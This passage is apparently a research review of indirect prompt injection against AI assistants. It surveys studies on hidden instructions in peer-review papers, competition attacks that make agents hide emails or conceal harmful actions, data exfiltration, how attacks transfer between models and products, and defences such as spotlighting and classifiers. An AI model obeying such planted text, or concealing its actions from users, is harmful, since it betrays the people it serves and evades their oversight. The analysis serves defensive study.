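In *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of whether an author could influence a reviewer who had asked a chatbot to write the review. They hid instructions in papers from two computer science conferences and gave the papers to two vendors' assistants in 5,600 trials. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of trials and Gemini in 86%.

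The test covered the product as well as the model, because the researchers uploaded the papers through the ordinary web interfaces. Torrielli (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review*, gives rates for four of the five kinds of instruction:

| What the hidden text asked for | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| A positive review | 93% | 86% |
| A negative review | 53% | 79% |
| A refusal to write any review | 80% | 90% |
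| A hidden marker in the review | 90% | 89% |

Prompt injections meant to win praise for a paper worked better on ChatGPT, while those meant to damage a rival's paper worked much better on Gemini. Comparing the assistants on only one of these goals would have been misleading about which was more vulnerable.

The rates allow a rough estimate of transfer. If the two assistants received matching trials, both must have followed the instructions in at least 64% of them, since 78% and 86% can't overlap by less. The transfer rate from ChatGPT to Gemini would then be at least 64 out of 78, or 82%. But Gemini followed the instructions in 86% of all trials, so an attack's success on ChatGPT adds little information about whether it will work on Gemini.

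These figures come from a preprint. According to Search Engine Journal, a later version published in *Scientometrics* in July 2026 covered 42,000 outputs and found higher rates. Requests for a positive review, a refusal or a visit to an outside website each succeeded more than 98% of the time on both assistants.

By contrast, *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of grading, found in about 40,000 trials that hidden instructions had negligible effects on most frontier models. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception when longer papers contained wordy instructions near the beginning or middle, and older, smaller models such as GPT-4o mini were highly susceptible. The studies used different tasks, and a grade can stay the same even if a review becomes kinder. Neither result is a general success rate for hidden text in documents, let alone for the assistants in Gmail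 or Outlook.

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, ran a much smaller test with a useful control. He gave Claude and OpenAI's Codex an algebra quiz with five visible problems and asked for a complete answer sheet. One version of the file contained hidden text that included a sixth problem, and the control version did not. Both assistants solved the sixth problem when it was in the file, and neither produced a sixth problem for the control version.

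The control makes it very likely that the hidden text caused the extra answer. But Howard recorded only one run per assistant on each version, so he rightly doesn't calculate a failure rate. Whether the attack transferred also depends on what counts as success. One harmless part of the payload, the sixth problem, transferred, but the payload as a whole failed on both assistants. Neither carried out a hidden request involving a cryptographic signature or visibly answered one asking which model it was, and both pointed out that the sixth problem wasn't on the printed page.

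A comparison of 12 consumer assistants shows why the entry stage should be recorded separately. In Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, testers gave each assistant a link to a page containing a review of invented earbuds and a hidden instruction. Only Mistral obeyed. According to the server logs, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot never fetched the page, so only nine assistants had a chance to obey. Copilot answered anyway and recommended a real product. Without the logs, a tester could have credited Copilot with resisting an attack that never reached it. The site is a marketing publication and nearly all its results come from single runs, so they are poor evidence for ranking the assistants.

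### Successful attacks replayed on other models

Public competitions can collect thousands of successful attacks, which researchers can then replay on other models. The clearest results come from a 2026 competition held by Gray Swan, an AI security company. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and operating a computer. In one, participants had to use a marketing email to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

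An attack generally counted as successful only if it produced the harmful action and left no sign of it in the assistant's final answer. By that standard, 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic had proposed the competition and its models did best, but participants saw randomised names instead of the models' real ones, so attackers are unlikely to have deliberately favoured any company's models.

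The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Every attack had already worked on at least one model, so these shares aren't base rates in the sense used above.

Transfer depended strongly on direction. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on every other model at rates between 44% and 81%. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although 25% to 64% worked on more vulnerable models. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time on each of the other models except Claude Opus 4.5, where they succeeded 1% to 5% of the time. A tester could therefore find much less transfer from a weak model to a strong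 one than in the reverse direction.

Many attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the model where they had originally succeeded. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models and on some of the weaker models. The researchers reran each attack only once per model, so individual results are unreliable, but the overall difference between directions of transfer is too large for that to explain. Participants could also adapt a successful attack from one model to the next during the competition, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

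The researchers found one group of 63 almost identical attacks that covered 21 scenarios and nine models. This is strong evidence that a single template can work on several vendors' models with small changes. The group contains only successful attacks, so it can't be used to calculate the template's transfer rate.

Of the replayed attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers added after the competition, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model is probably more resistant, but part of the gap may come from how the attacks were selected, since the collection included attacks that participants had developed on Gemini 2.5 Pro but none developed on Gemini 3 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues report that results from an earlier Gray Swan competition in 2025 also showed that model family and training mattered more to robustness than general ability.

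Abdelnabi and colleagues did a similar replay with the LLMail-Inject emails, this time on models the contest hadn't used:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B, trained to resist injection | 32% |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning | 23% |

People had written these emails to beat Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini, and nobody adjusted them for the new models. The results therefore support the claim that attacks can transfer directly between models, including to one from a different company, Meta. They don't establish transfer between office suites, because every model ran in the organisers' own simulated assistant.

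The organisers also tested GPT-4o in a different product. They put the same emails in a data file and gave it to a simple coding assistant that could send alerts, and 37% still worked, down from 58%. They then tested adapted transfer by having a model rewrite successful attacks for other goals. The rewritten attacks deleted calendar events in 45% of cases and uploaded files in 28%.

In a final experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new attacks from a list of techniques that the contest's participants had used. Ninety (18%) worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten (2%) on GPT-5.2. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 no feedback about which attacks failed, so a persistent attacker could probably achieve much higher rates.

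### INFUSE and the effect of the software around a model

In October 2026, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Vanderbilt University published *INFUSE*, a benchmark that compares 19 models in the same agent software. It has 40 long tasks, such as fixing programs and organising files, and 56 attack scenarios. The agent works in an isolated environment through a terminal, a text interface for giving a computer commands. Planted instructions could appear in a file, a file name, a settings file or a program's output. The researchers left out combinations of task and attack that didn't fit together, then ran 26,220 attacks without added defences.

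A judging model, GPT-4o-mini, classed an average of 19.6% of runs as compromised. It was supposed to count a run only if the planted text influenced what the agent did, not if the agent merely noticed or quoted it. The lowest credible figure was 8.4%, for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-Nano, and the highest was 41.9%, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as robustness because a spending limit cut its runs short.

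A model's vendor was a poor predictor of how often attacks succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 8.4% to 33.8% across OpenAI's five models and from 17.6% to 41.9% across Google's four Gemini models. GPT-5 was compromised twice as often as GPT-5.4. The models also faced different numbers of attacks, from 94 to nearly 2,000, so small gaps between their rates may not mean much.

These are base rates for models in a single piece of software, Mini-SWE-Agent. INFUSE also tests transfer between products more directly. The researchers reran combinations of task and attack that had worked in Mini-SWE-Agent, using the same model in Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. Both are coding assistants that give the model a structured set of tools.

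| Model and new software | Combinations rerun | Still worked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 25 | 28% | 14–48% |
| GPT-4o-mini in Claude Code | 122 | 19% | 13–27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview in Claude Code | 98 | 36% | 27–46% |
| GPT-4o-mini in Codex CLI | 118 | 21% | 15–29% |
| GPT-5-Nano in Codex CLI | 43 | 9% | 4–22% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI | 50 | 16% | 8–29% |

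Of 456 combinations, 102 still worked, a transfer rate of 22.4%. More than three quarters of the previously successful attacks therefore failed when the software changed but the model stayed the same. Some would probably have failed in the original software too, because an attack that worked once does not always work again. The replay included only attacks that had already succeeded, so its figures can't be compared with a base rate for Claude Code or Codex CLI.

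Of the 90 combinations run with GPT-4o-mini in both coding assistants, 22.2% worked in Claude Code and 17.8% in Codex CLI, a difference small enough to be chance. INFUSE gives good reason to doubt that a model's score in one product will hold in another. But terminal agents have much broader powers than Copilot in Outlook, so an office suite might weaken an attack more or less than a terminal agent does.

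### Why benchmarks don't measure deployed suites

Early benchmarks tested only part of the attack chain. BIPIA, first released in 2023, put hostile text directly into a model's prompt, according to Nguyen and colleagues. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model follows injected instructions, but it skips retrieval and any later steps the agent would have to take. Newer benchmarks cover more of the chain, but they still run models in software that the researchers built or chose, which lacks most of what Microsoft or Google adds to its own assistant.

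Filters are the most obvious omission. Some vendors apply them by default, but Gray Swan asked those vendors to turn them off so that it could compare the models themselves. The main phase of LLMail-Inject did include defences, and they caught all but 3,000 of the roughly 24,400 emails that made the model call the tool correctly. Without those defences, about eight times as many emails would have succeeded.

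However, deployed suites aren't necessarily safer than a benchmark suggests. A suite may contain a route for data to leave that the benchmark lacks, such as the relays used in EchoLeak and SearchLeak. Benchmarks that use a fixed set of simple attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. Meta SecAlign let through fewer than 5% of attacks on earlier benchmarks but 32% in the LLMail-Inject replay, while GPT-5's rate rose from at most 0.2% on several agent benchmarks to 23%. Gray Swan's participants also had two advantages over a stranger emailing Ingrid, since they could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger.

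Unannounced updates make results hard to repeat. Researchers who use a model through a developer interface can often name its exact version, but Copilot's automatic setting may choose a different model the next day, and a vendor can change a filter without notice. If a tester tries Copilot in March and Gemini in June, a difference in results may come from updates made in between. Running both tests in the same week, in alternating order, reduces this problem, but the assistants may have changed by the time someone reads the results a year later.

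An organisation's settings, often called tenant settings, can also change the result. PromptArmor says administrators can stop users downloading files from a SharePoint site, which would block the download links its attack relied on. The same setting stops them opening those files in Word or Excel, so many firms presumably leave it off. Miggo's data-theft attack through Google Calendar likewise depended on who could see an event's description. Two customers of one vendor could therefore get different results from the same payload, even with the same model on the same day.

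Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. INFUSE used both its judging model and a set of automatic checks for evidence such as stolen files or changed passwords, and the two methods ranked some models differently:

| Model | Judging model | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% |

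Sonnet looks safer than Haiku according to the judging model but less safe according to the checks. The judging model agreed only moderately with people's judgments and tended to miss compromised runs. A committee of three models agreed with people much more closely.

Gray Swan counts an attack as successful only if the assistant also conceals it, which lowers its figures further. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final answer met the conditions in only about half of those, so the published rate is 8.5%. Concealment matters if an alert user could still undo the damage. If the assistant has already sent a confidential file to a stranger, Ingrid's firm has lost the file whether or not the assistant mentions it.

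A direct test of two office suites could be small. A researcher with a test account on each could write 50 harmless calendar requests and send every one to both assistants five times, for 500 attempts in total. If she recorded the model setting, the tenant settings and the stage that each attempt reached, she could calculate both base rates, the transfer rate in each direction and how often a successful payload works again on the same assistant.

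## Why attacks transfer and why they fail to

An attack transfers if the second assistant has the weakness that the attack exploited in the first. Two assistants could share a weakness because of how language models receive text, how companies train those models, which model the assistants run, or which file formats and web technology the assistants use. These explanations predict different patterns of transfer, so evidence can count for or against each.

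### One context for instructions and data

Everything an assistant reads enters one context, and nothing enforces a boundary between the user's instructions and other people's text. Paterson, in *"Disregard that!" attacks*, argues that this makes any untrusted text dangerous, including files on an office network where anyone can save a document. Firmer instructions from the developer don't solve the problem, because an attacker can counter them in the same context. Passing requests to a second model doesn't solve it either, because hostile text can be passed along with them.

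*Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data, similarly argues that mixing trusted and untrusted text is a common design pattern and that its attack doesn't depend on the quirks of any one model. But the researchers tested the attack on a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, and avoided commercial systems because of legal risk and the vendors' terms of service.

If this design is the cause, every assistant that has it should be vulnerable to some injections, whoever makes it. The results of Gray Swan's competition are consistent with this. Dziemian and colleagues counted 37 scenarios and report that attackers succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them and against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in 13.

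This explanation would be wrong if an assistant read untrusted text in the same context as its instructions and never obeyed it, however long skilled attackers tried. Claude Opus 5 comes closest. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. But that result includes the safeguards in Anthropic's own software, and attackers in a more general Gray Swan test succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

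In June 2026 Willison discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, and warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through. If the attempts were independent, their failure would put the success rate of that kind of attack below about 0.06%, but this bound wouldn't apply to more sophisticated attacks.

A shared design also can't explain why the same text works on one model and fails on another. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) compares two models of similar size that did equally well on ordinary tasks. Injections succeeded 47.0% of the time on Qwen-2.5 7B and 27.1% on Llama-3.1 8B. The researchers suggest the difference may come from training or from the format in which each model receives a conversation.

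### Similar training and similar representations

Companies use broadly similar methods to train their models to follow instructions. A model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and models with similar training may represent the same text in similar ways. Text that misleads one model might therefore mislead another. If this explanation is right, payloads should transfer best between the most similar models.

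Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this idea on jailbreaks. They used 20 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) from three families. To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, which they called its neighbours. The similarity score is the overlap between the two models' sets of neighbours:

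similarity = neighbour links found in both models ÷ neighbour links found in either model

They then ran each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times on every model. For each pair of models, they measured how well a jailbreak's average score on one predicted its success on the other. The prediction was never poor for highly similar models. It was also good for some dissimilar pairs, so close similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for jailbreaks to transfer.

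To test whether similarity between models helps jailbreaks transfer, the researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, using three pairs of models. In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator became more likely to work on the model it had imitated. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation would be, although the training may have changed more than the measured similarity.

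It is less clear how far the result applies to prompt injection, since a planted request to create a calendar entry contains nothing the model would normally refuse. Angell and colleagues also used single prompts, without tools or retrieved documents. Their work makes it plausible that similar models would misjudge the same planted text, but they didn't test that.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Its researchers automatically optimised injections against one small model, Qwen3-4B, and then tried them unchanged on others. Injections tuned to a single task succeeded 61% of the time on the original model and 25% on a larger Qwen model. For those tuned to many tasks, the success rate fell from 48% to 36%. Both kinds succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the highest success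 rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 7.7%. These results fit the similarity explanation, which predicts transfer within a model family and little outside it.

This explanation would be weaker if attacks transferred as easily between unrelated models as between related ones. Attacks written by people come closer to doing this than optimised text does. In Gray Swan's competition, one participant wrote all 63 of the nearly identical attacks that worked on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the competition's attacks into 27 strategies. The strategy with the highest overall success rate was among the best against OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open-weight models, while some others worked well only against particular families. Optimised text may exploit details of one model family, while human persuasion may exploit something that most models learn when companies train them to be helpful.

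Similarity also can't explain why attacks transfer better in one direction than the other, since it is the same in both directions. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that injections that worked on GPT-5 transferred to other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on the weaker DeepSeek-R1. Dziemian and colleagues found a similar imbalance and suggest that an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness to beat a well-defended model.

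Different base rates would produce an imbalance even without any such weakness. Suppose 2% of payloads work on assistant A and 40% work on assistant B, independently of each other. Of the payloads that work on A, 40% will also work on B, but only 2% of those that work on B will also work on A. Base rates don't fully explain the Gray Swan replay, though, because the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked well on every other model, even Gemini 3 Pro, which resisted most of the collection. Some attacks seem stronger than others on nearly every model.

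### Injections that researchers designed to transfer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, tried to produce injections that would work on several models without further changes. Their injections had an average success rate of 49.6% across five models. The average is 44.1% without the model they had used to develop the attacks.

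| Model | Starting prompts | Finished attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, used for development | 58.0% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 60.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.2% | 23.2% |

The finished attacks did best on the development model and its close relative, which again fits the similarity explanation. On the other four models, the method raised the average from 41.3% by only about three percentage points, and it made no difference on GPT-4o-mini, the only closed commercial model. Most of the transfer therefore came from the starting prompts, which the researchers assembled from attacks that people wrote for an online game.

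Success also depended heavily on the task. A separate set of expert-written prompts never succeeded on GPT-4o-mini in the five main tasks, but succeeded 32% of the time in two others.

These were direct injections, which skip retrieval, and the tasks needed no tools. Resistance to such attacks may not carry over to planted text. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 resisted injections from the chat better than those from tools and outside content.

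### One model in several products

If two vendors' products run the same model, a payload that misleads the model in one product should often mislead it in the other. Copilot in Excel, running on Claude, and Anthropic's own Excel assistant are the obvious pair to test. Upgrading the shared model should also weaken the attack in both products.

Most of INFUSE's successful attacks failed when only the software changed, so sharing a model is not enough for reliable transfer. It could still make transfer more likely. The replay included no pairs of products with different models, and their transfer rate might have been even lower. To refute this explanation, a tester would have to find that payloads transfer as often between products with different models as between products with the same one.

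Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.8 also suggest that a model behaves differently in different products. VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 7.03% for coding and 31.5% in the browser, before Anthropic's safeguards were applied. The attacks differed too, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the product.

A shared model can't explain why false security warnings appeared in both Gemini and Copilot, because Copilot doesn't run on Google's models. Shared models may matter more for other pairs of assistants, since Microsoft now buys models from two outside companies that also sell office tools.

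### Shared formats and web display

Office suites exchange the same kinds of email, invitation and document, and many people use them through the same few browsers. Attacks should therefore reach the assistants and send data out in similar ways, even if the models have nothing in common. As expected, hidden text in HTML email and data leaks through images have both affected several vendors. The browser-extension attack is the clearest example.

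Two assistants that open the same file don't necessarily pass the same text to their models, as FireTail's test of invisible characters showed. A shared format lets an attacker try the same file on both, but each assistant's product layer determines what its model receives.

A tester could measure how much formatting helps attacks transfer by sending the same instruction to two assistants, once hidden in a formatted email and once as plain visible text. If the instruction transferred equally often in both forms, the formatting would have contributed nothing. The reports on Copilot and Gemini don't include this comparison, so the evidence that formatting helps comes from separate examples.

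### Where an attack fails on the second assistant

The email that put soup on Ingrid's calendar may not work if the caterer sends it to Tomas. His assistant may rank search results differently and never retrieve the email. It may remove the hidden text before the model runs, or a filter may block the whole message as suspicious.

Even if the text reaches the model, the model may ignore it. Some attacks imitate a format that one model recognises and another doesn't. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this may be one reason the competition's most successful strategy fell slightly behind several others when they replayed attacks on different models.

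A model that follows an injected instruction can carry it out only if the assistant has the necessary tools and permissions. Tomas's assistant may be able to read his calendar but not add events, or to add events but not invite outsiders. It may also ask him to confirm the entry. To steal data, the attacker also needs a working way to send it out.

These differences don't always protect the second assistant. If Tomas's assistant can create events without asking and Ingrid's can't, an attack that failed at her firm may succeed at his.

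### Whether the model or the product decides the harm

Some security researchers think the product layer, meaning the software around the model, matters most. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and concluded that the flaws lay in how that software made and passed on decisions about trust. On this view, injection only delivers the attack, and the harm depends on what the software allows. The lethal trifecta supports this view, since a vendor can prevent data theft even if the model still follows injected instructions.

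The counter-argument is that models differ widely in how often they obey. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a test with injected documents, found these average success rates:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% |

The differences also depended on the attacker's goal. Attempts to steal data succeeded 2% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5 and 40% on GPT-4o, but attempts to make GPT-4o falsify information succeeded every time. GPT-4o is an old model and the bottom three in the table are small, so the models that a buyer of office software would choose between differ less than those in the table.

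Recent models still differ widely in how well they resist prompt injection. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts: 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, although the benchmark is Gray Swan's.

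Anthropic has also published figures that separate the two effects within one product, its browser assistant Claude for Chrome. Anthropic tested four models against the same automated attacker, first without safeguards and then with two versions of them:

| Model | Model only | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
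| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Replacing the most vulnerable model with the least vulnerable cut the attack success rate by a factor of 1.7, while the improved safeguards cut it by a factor of five to seven. Haiku with those safeguards was safer than Opus without them. However, all four models came from one company, and Schneier's figures show a tenfold gap between companies. The tester's choice of models and products therefore partly determines whether the model or the product seems more important.

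The two positions are compatible because an attack has to succeed at every stage of the chain. The model mainly affects whether the assistant obeys the injected instructions. The product layer affects every stage, including obedience, since it supplies the system instructions and the markers around retrieved text. If one model obeys ten times as often as another in otherwise identical products, harm is about ten times as likely. If the product has no channel for sending data out, data theft is impossible with either model. The product layer therefore limits how much harm an attack can do, and the model strongly influences how often that harm occurs.

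Vendors' own reports are a poor basis for comparing companies. VentureBeat warns against comparing OpenAI's score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's 31.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI reports the share of known attacks that failed, while Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeeded when the attacker adapted to the model. More useful evidence may come from a three-week public contest that Gray Swan is running on production agents, in the software customers use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far, though the report comes from Reflection, one of the contest's sponsors.

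### Whether more capable models are more vulnerable

People often claim that better models are easier to inject because they follow instructions better. This claim goes back to models that could barely follow instructions. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) describes tests from 2022 in which Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, appeared four times as vulnerable as Ada, the smallest. Injected instructions fail on a model that can't carry out arbitrary requests. Even then, vulnerability didn't always increase with size, since Babbage seemed more vulnerable than the larger Curie.

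*Silent Egress* expects better tool use and reasoning to make it easier for newer models to carry out complicated injections. It also argues that a model which followed instructions perfectly would follow injected ones too. That is true only if the model doesn't distinguish its user's instructions from those in the content it reads.

Some recent results support the claim that more capable models are more vulnerable. In *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), the most capable of three Llama models without special defences was the most vulnerable on every benchmark. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found that larger document-ranking models were usually easier to manipulate. The trend was fairly steady for Google's Gemma 3 models and irregular for Alibaba's Qwen3. In *Readable Before Actionable*, however, the attack success rate was slightly lower for the 14B version of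 Qwen-2.5, at 42.5%, than for the 7B version, although the researchers ran the larger model in a compressed form.

Commercial models don't follow the predicted pattern. In Gray Swan's competition, the Claude models became more resistant as they became more capable, with attack success rates of 1.3% on Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5. In INFUSE, GPT-5 was more vulnerable than both the newer GPT-5.4 and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly equal scores on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

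Across all 13 models in the competition, more capable models, as measured by science scores, tended to be slightly less vulnerable (correlation −0.31). With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the true relationship could be strongly negative or mildly positive.

The claim is therefore reasonable for models not trained to resist injection, but wrong as a general rule about current ones. In *Meta-SecAlign*, defensive training reduced the attack success rate for all three Llama models, which helps explain the difference. Greater capability may still make a successful attack worse, as Opus 4.7's more thorough search did in the Copilot Cowork test.

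### What carries over at each stage

The causes affect different stages of the attack chain, so an attacker who moves to another vendor's assistant can reuse some stages but has to rebuild others. The last column gives a rating of the evidence about transfer between vendors.

| Stage | Usually common | Product-specific | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Email, invitations and shared files; text that people don't see | Search, text cleaning, filters, calendar settings | Moderate. Researchers have used the same entry points on Copilot and Gemini, but in separate tests. |
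| Obedience | One context for all text; training to follow instructions | Choice of model, training against injection, system instructions | Strong for models in test software. Weak for deployed office suites, which lack published transfer rates. |
| Action | Reading and summarising the user's material | Tools, permissions, confirmation steps | Moderate. Many attacks fail when the software changes, but the best figures come from coding agents. |
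| Outcome: data theft | Access to private data; browsers that load outside content | Exit channels, allowlists, sharing settings | Good evidence that exit channels differ. Weak evidence that a complete attack transfers. |
| Outcome: false output | An answer that the user may trust | Warnings, source references, display | Moderate. Two similar pairs of attacks worked on Copilot and Gemini, without success rates. |

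## Which defences work across vendors

A vendor that learns of an attack on a competitor's assistant can try to copy the competitor's fix. Ordinary code that blocks outside images works much the same way with any model, but a warning that makes one model cautious may have little effect on another. Customers have fewer options than vendors because a firm that uses Gemini can change the assistant's settings but can't retrain the model or add a filter inside it.

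### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft, alters retrieved text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text, datamarking puts a marker between all the words, and encoding rewrites the text in a standard code that a capable model can read. In each case, the system instructions describe the change and tell the model not to obey anything in the altered text.

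The researchers generated 1,000 documents containing attacks that told the model to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised these documents without a defence, more than half of the attacks succeeded. A warning in the system instructions barely helped, and delimiting cut the success rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to zero. When the task was answering questions, 8.0% of attacks still succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo with datamarking, and 1.0% against GPT-4.

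Datamarking didn't lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four language benchmarks. Encoding lowered them sharply, although GPT-4 performed well with encoding on most of the tests. All the attacks had the same simple goal, and nobody adapted them to the defence. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting because more effective methods are also easy to implement. They also note that an attacker who knew the system instructions could easily defeat delimiting.

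Other vendors can adopt spotlighting without retraining their models, and Google has tried it on Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts markers every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. Microsoft's researchers thought the markers worked by giving the model a continuous signal of where the text came from, but Google's researchers found that they mainly disrupt how the model splits hostile phrases into tokens, the short pieces of text it processes.

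Google's researchers think the defence's benefit depends on how a particular model splits text, and they expect it to be weak in some languages. A vendor could copy the technique in an afternoon but would still need to measure how well it works on its own model.

A more recent paper, *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026), reports much worse results for spotlighting, with nearly every attack succeeding on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. But the agent securely completed only 9 of 120 ordinary tasks, with or without spotlighting, so the test setup was probably part of the problem.

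### Training models to rank instructions

Vendors can also train a model to give some sources of text more authority than others. In 2024 OpenAI's researchers proposed an "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank text from tools. A model trained this way should treat the caterer's line as something to summarise, even though it is worded as a command. Google has also trained Gemini to resist injections.

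Training adds no extra step to each request, but it gives no firm guarantee. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) groups training with markers and most filters as defences that rely on what a model has learned to do. Good results can also depend on the test. In the LLMail-Inject replay, attacks succeeded far more often against Meta SecAlign and GPT-5 than they had in earlier benchmarks.

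Other vendors can adopt the method, but each has to train its own models. The benefit comes with the model, so it can reach a competitor's customers. Microsoft's customers benefit from Anthropic's training when Copilot runs on Claude, but they may lose that benefit when Copilot's automatic setting sends the next request to a different model.

### Classifiers

Microsoft released Prompt Shields as a public preview in March 2024. According to *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (Zarfati, 2024), it protects applications from both direct and indirect attacks. Developers can use it in their own applications. Because it runs separately from the main model, it could in principle screen text for any vendor's assistant, but only Google could put such a filter between Gmail and Gemini.

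Attackers have repeatedly got past classifiers. EchoLeak and ReLeak both evaded Microsoft's, and most teams that attempted the data-theft level of LLMail-Inject eventually beat a text classifier. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that even a detector that catches 99% of attacks is inadequate, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. This is a good reason not to rely on a classifier alone, but a weaker reason not to use one at all, since it can still stop careless attackers and force others to make many attempts that the vendor might notice.

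### The same defences on three models

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether a defence carries over. It tests delimiting, a publicly available classifier and Tool Filter with three models on AgentDojo. Tool Filter asks the model at the start to discard any tools the task doesn't need. This is a form of least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its task requires.

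Each cell gives the average attack success rate, followed by the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Defence | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% / 78.4% | 38.9% / 72.2% | 33.2% / 85.6% |
| Delimiting | 27.3% / 72.2% | 39.2% / 70.1% | 28.1% / 85.6% |
| Classifier | 9.8% / 41.2% | 14.2% / 36.1% | 17.9% / 54.6% |
| Tool Filter | 5.6% / 72.2% | 7.0% / 73.2% | 0% / 6.2% |

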